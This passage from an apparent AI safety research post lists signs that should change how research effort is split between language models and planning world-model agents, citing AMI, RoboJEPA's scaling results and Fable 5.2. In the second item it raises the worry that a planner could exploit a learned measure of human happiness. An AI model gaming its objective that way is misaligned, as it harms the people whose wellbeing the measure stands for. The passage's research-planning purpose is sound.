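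### Signs that should change the split

- A company deploys agents that plan minutes or hours ahead by searching through predicted results. This would be the clearest reason to raise p. AMI's hoped-for industrial applications in 2027 are an early place to look, but only if the planner still runs after deployment and engineers haven't replaced it with a faster network.
- Developers train cost functions on human feedback at scale. Present research planners mostly measure the distance to a goal image, which tells us little about Byrnes's worry that a planner would exploit a learned measure of human happiness. Feedback-trained costs would make that worry testable, and would make experience with language models' reward training more useful.
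- Larger world models keep improving on longer tasks. In *RoboJEPA*, only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often dropped it. Since the paper's scaling law predicts a model's error before anyone trains it, researchers might see this sign coming.
- AMI or its rivals stop releasing models. Outside researchers would then have less chance to test the designs that matter, which lowers the value of their work even if a shift becomes more likely.
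- General-purpose language models keep gaining on specialized systems at controlling robots, as Fable 5.2 did in November. This would lower the chance of a full shift and favor work on language models, or on hybrids in which they set the goals.
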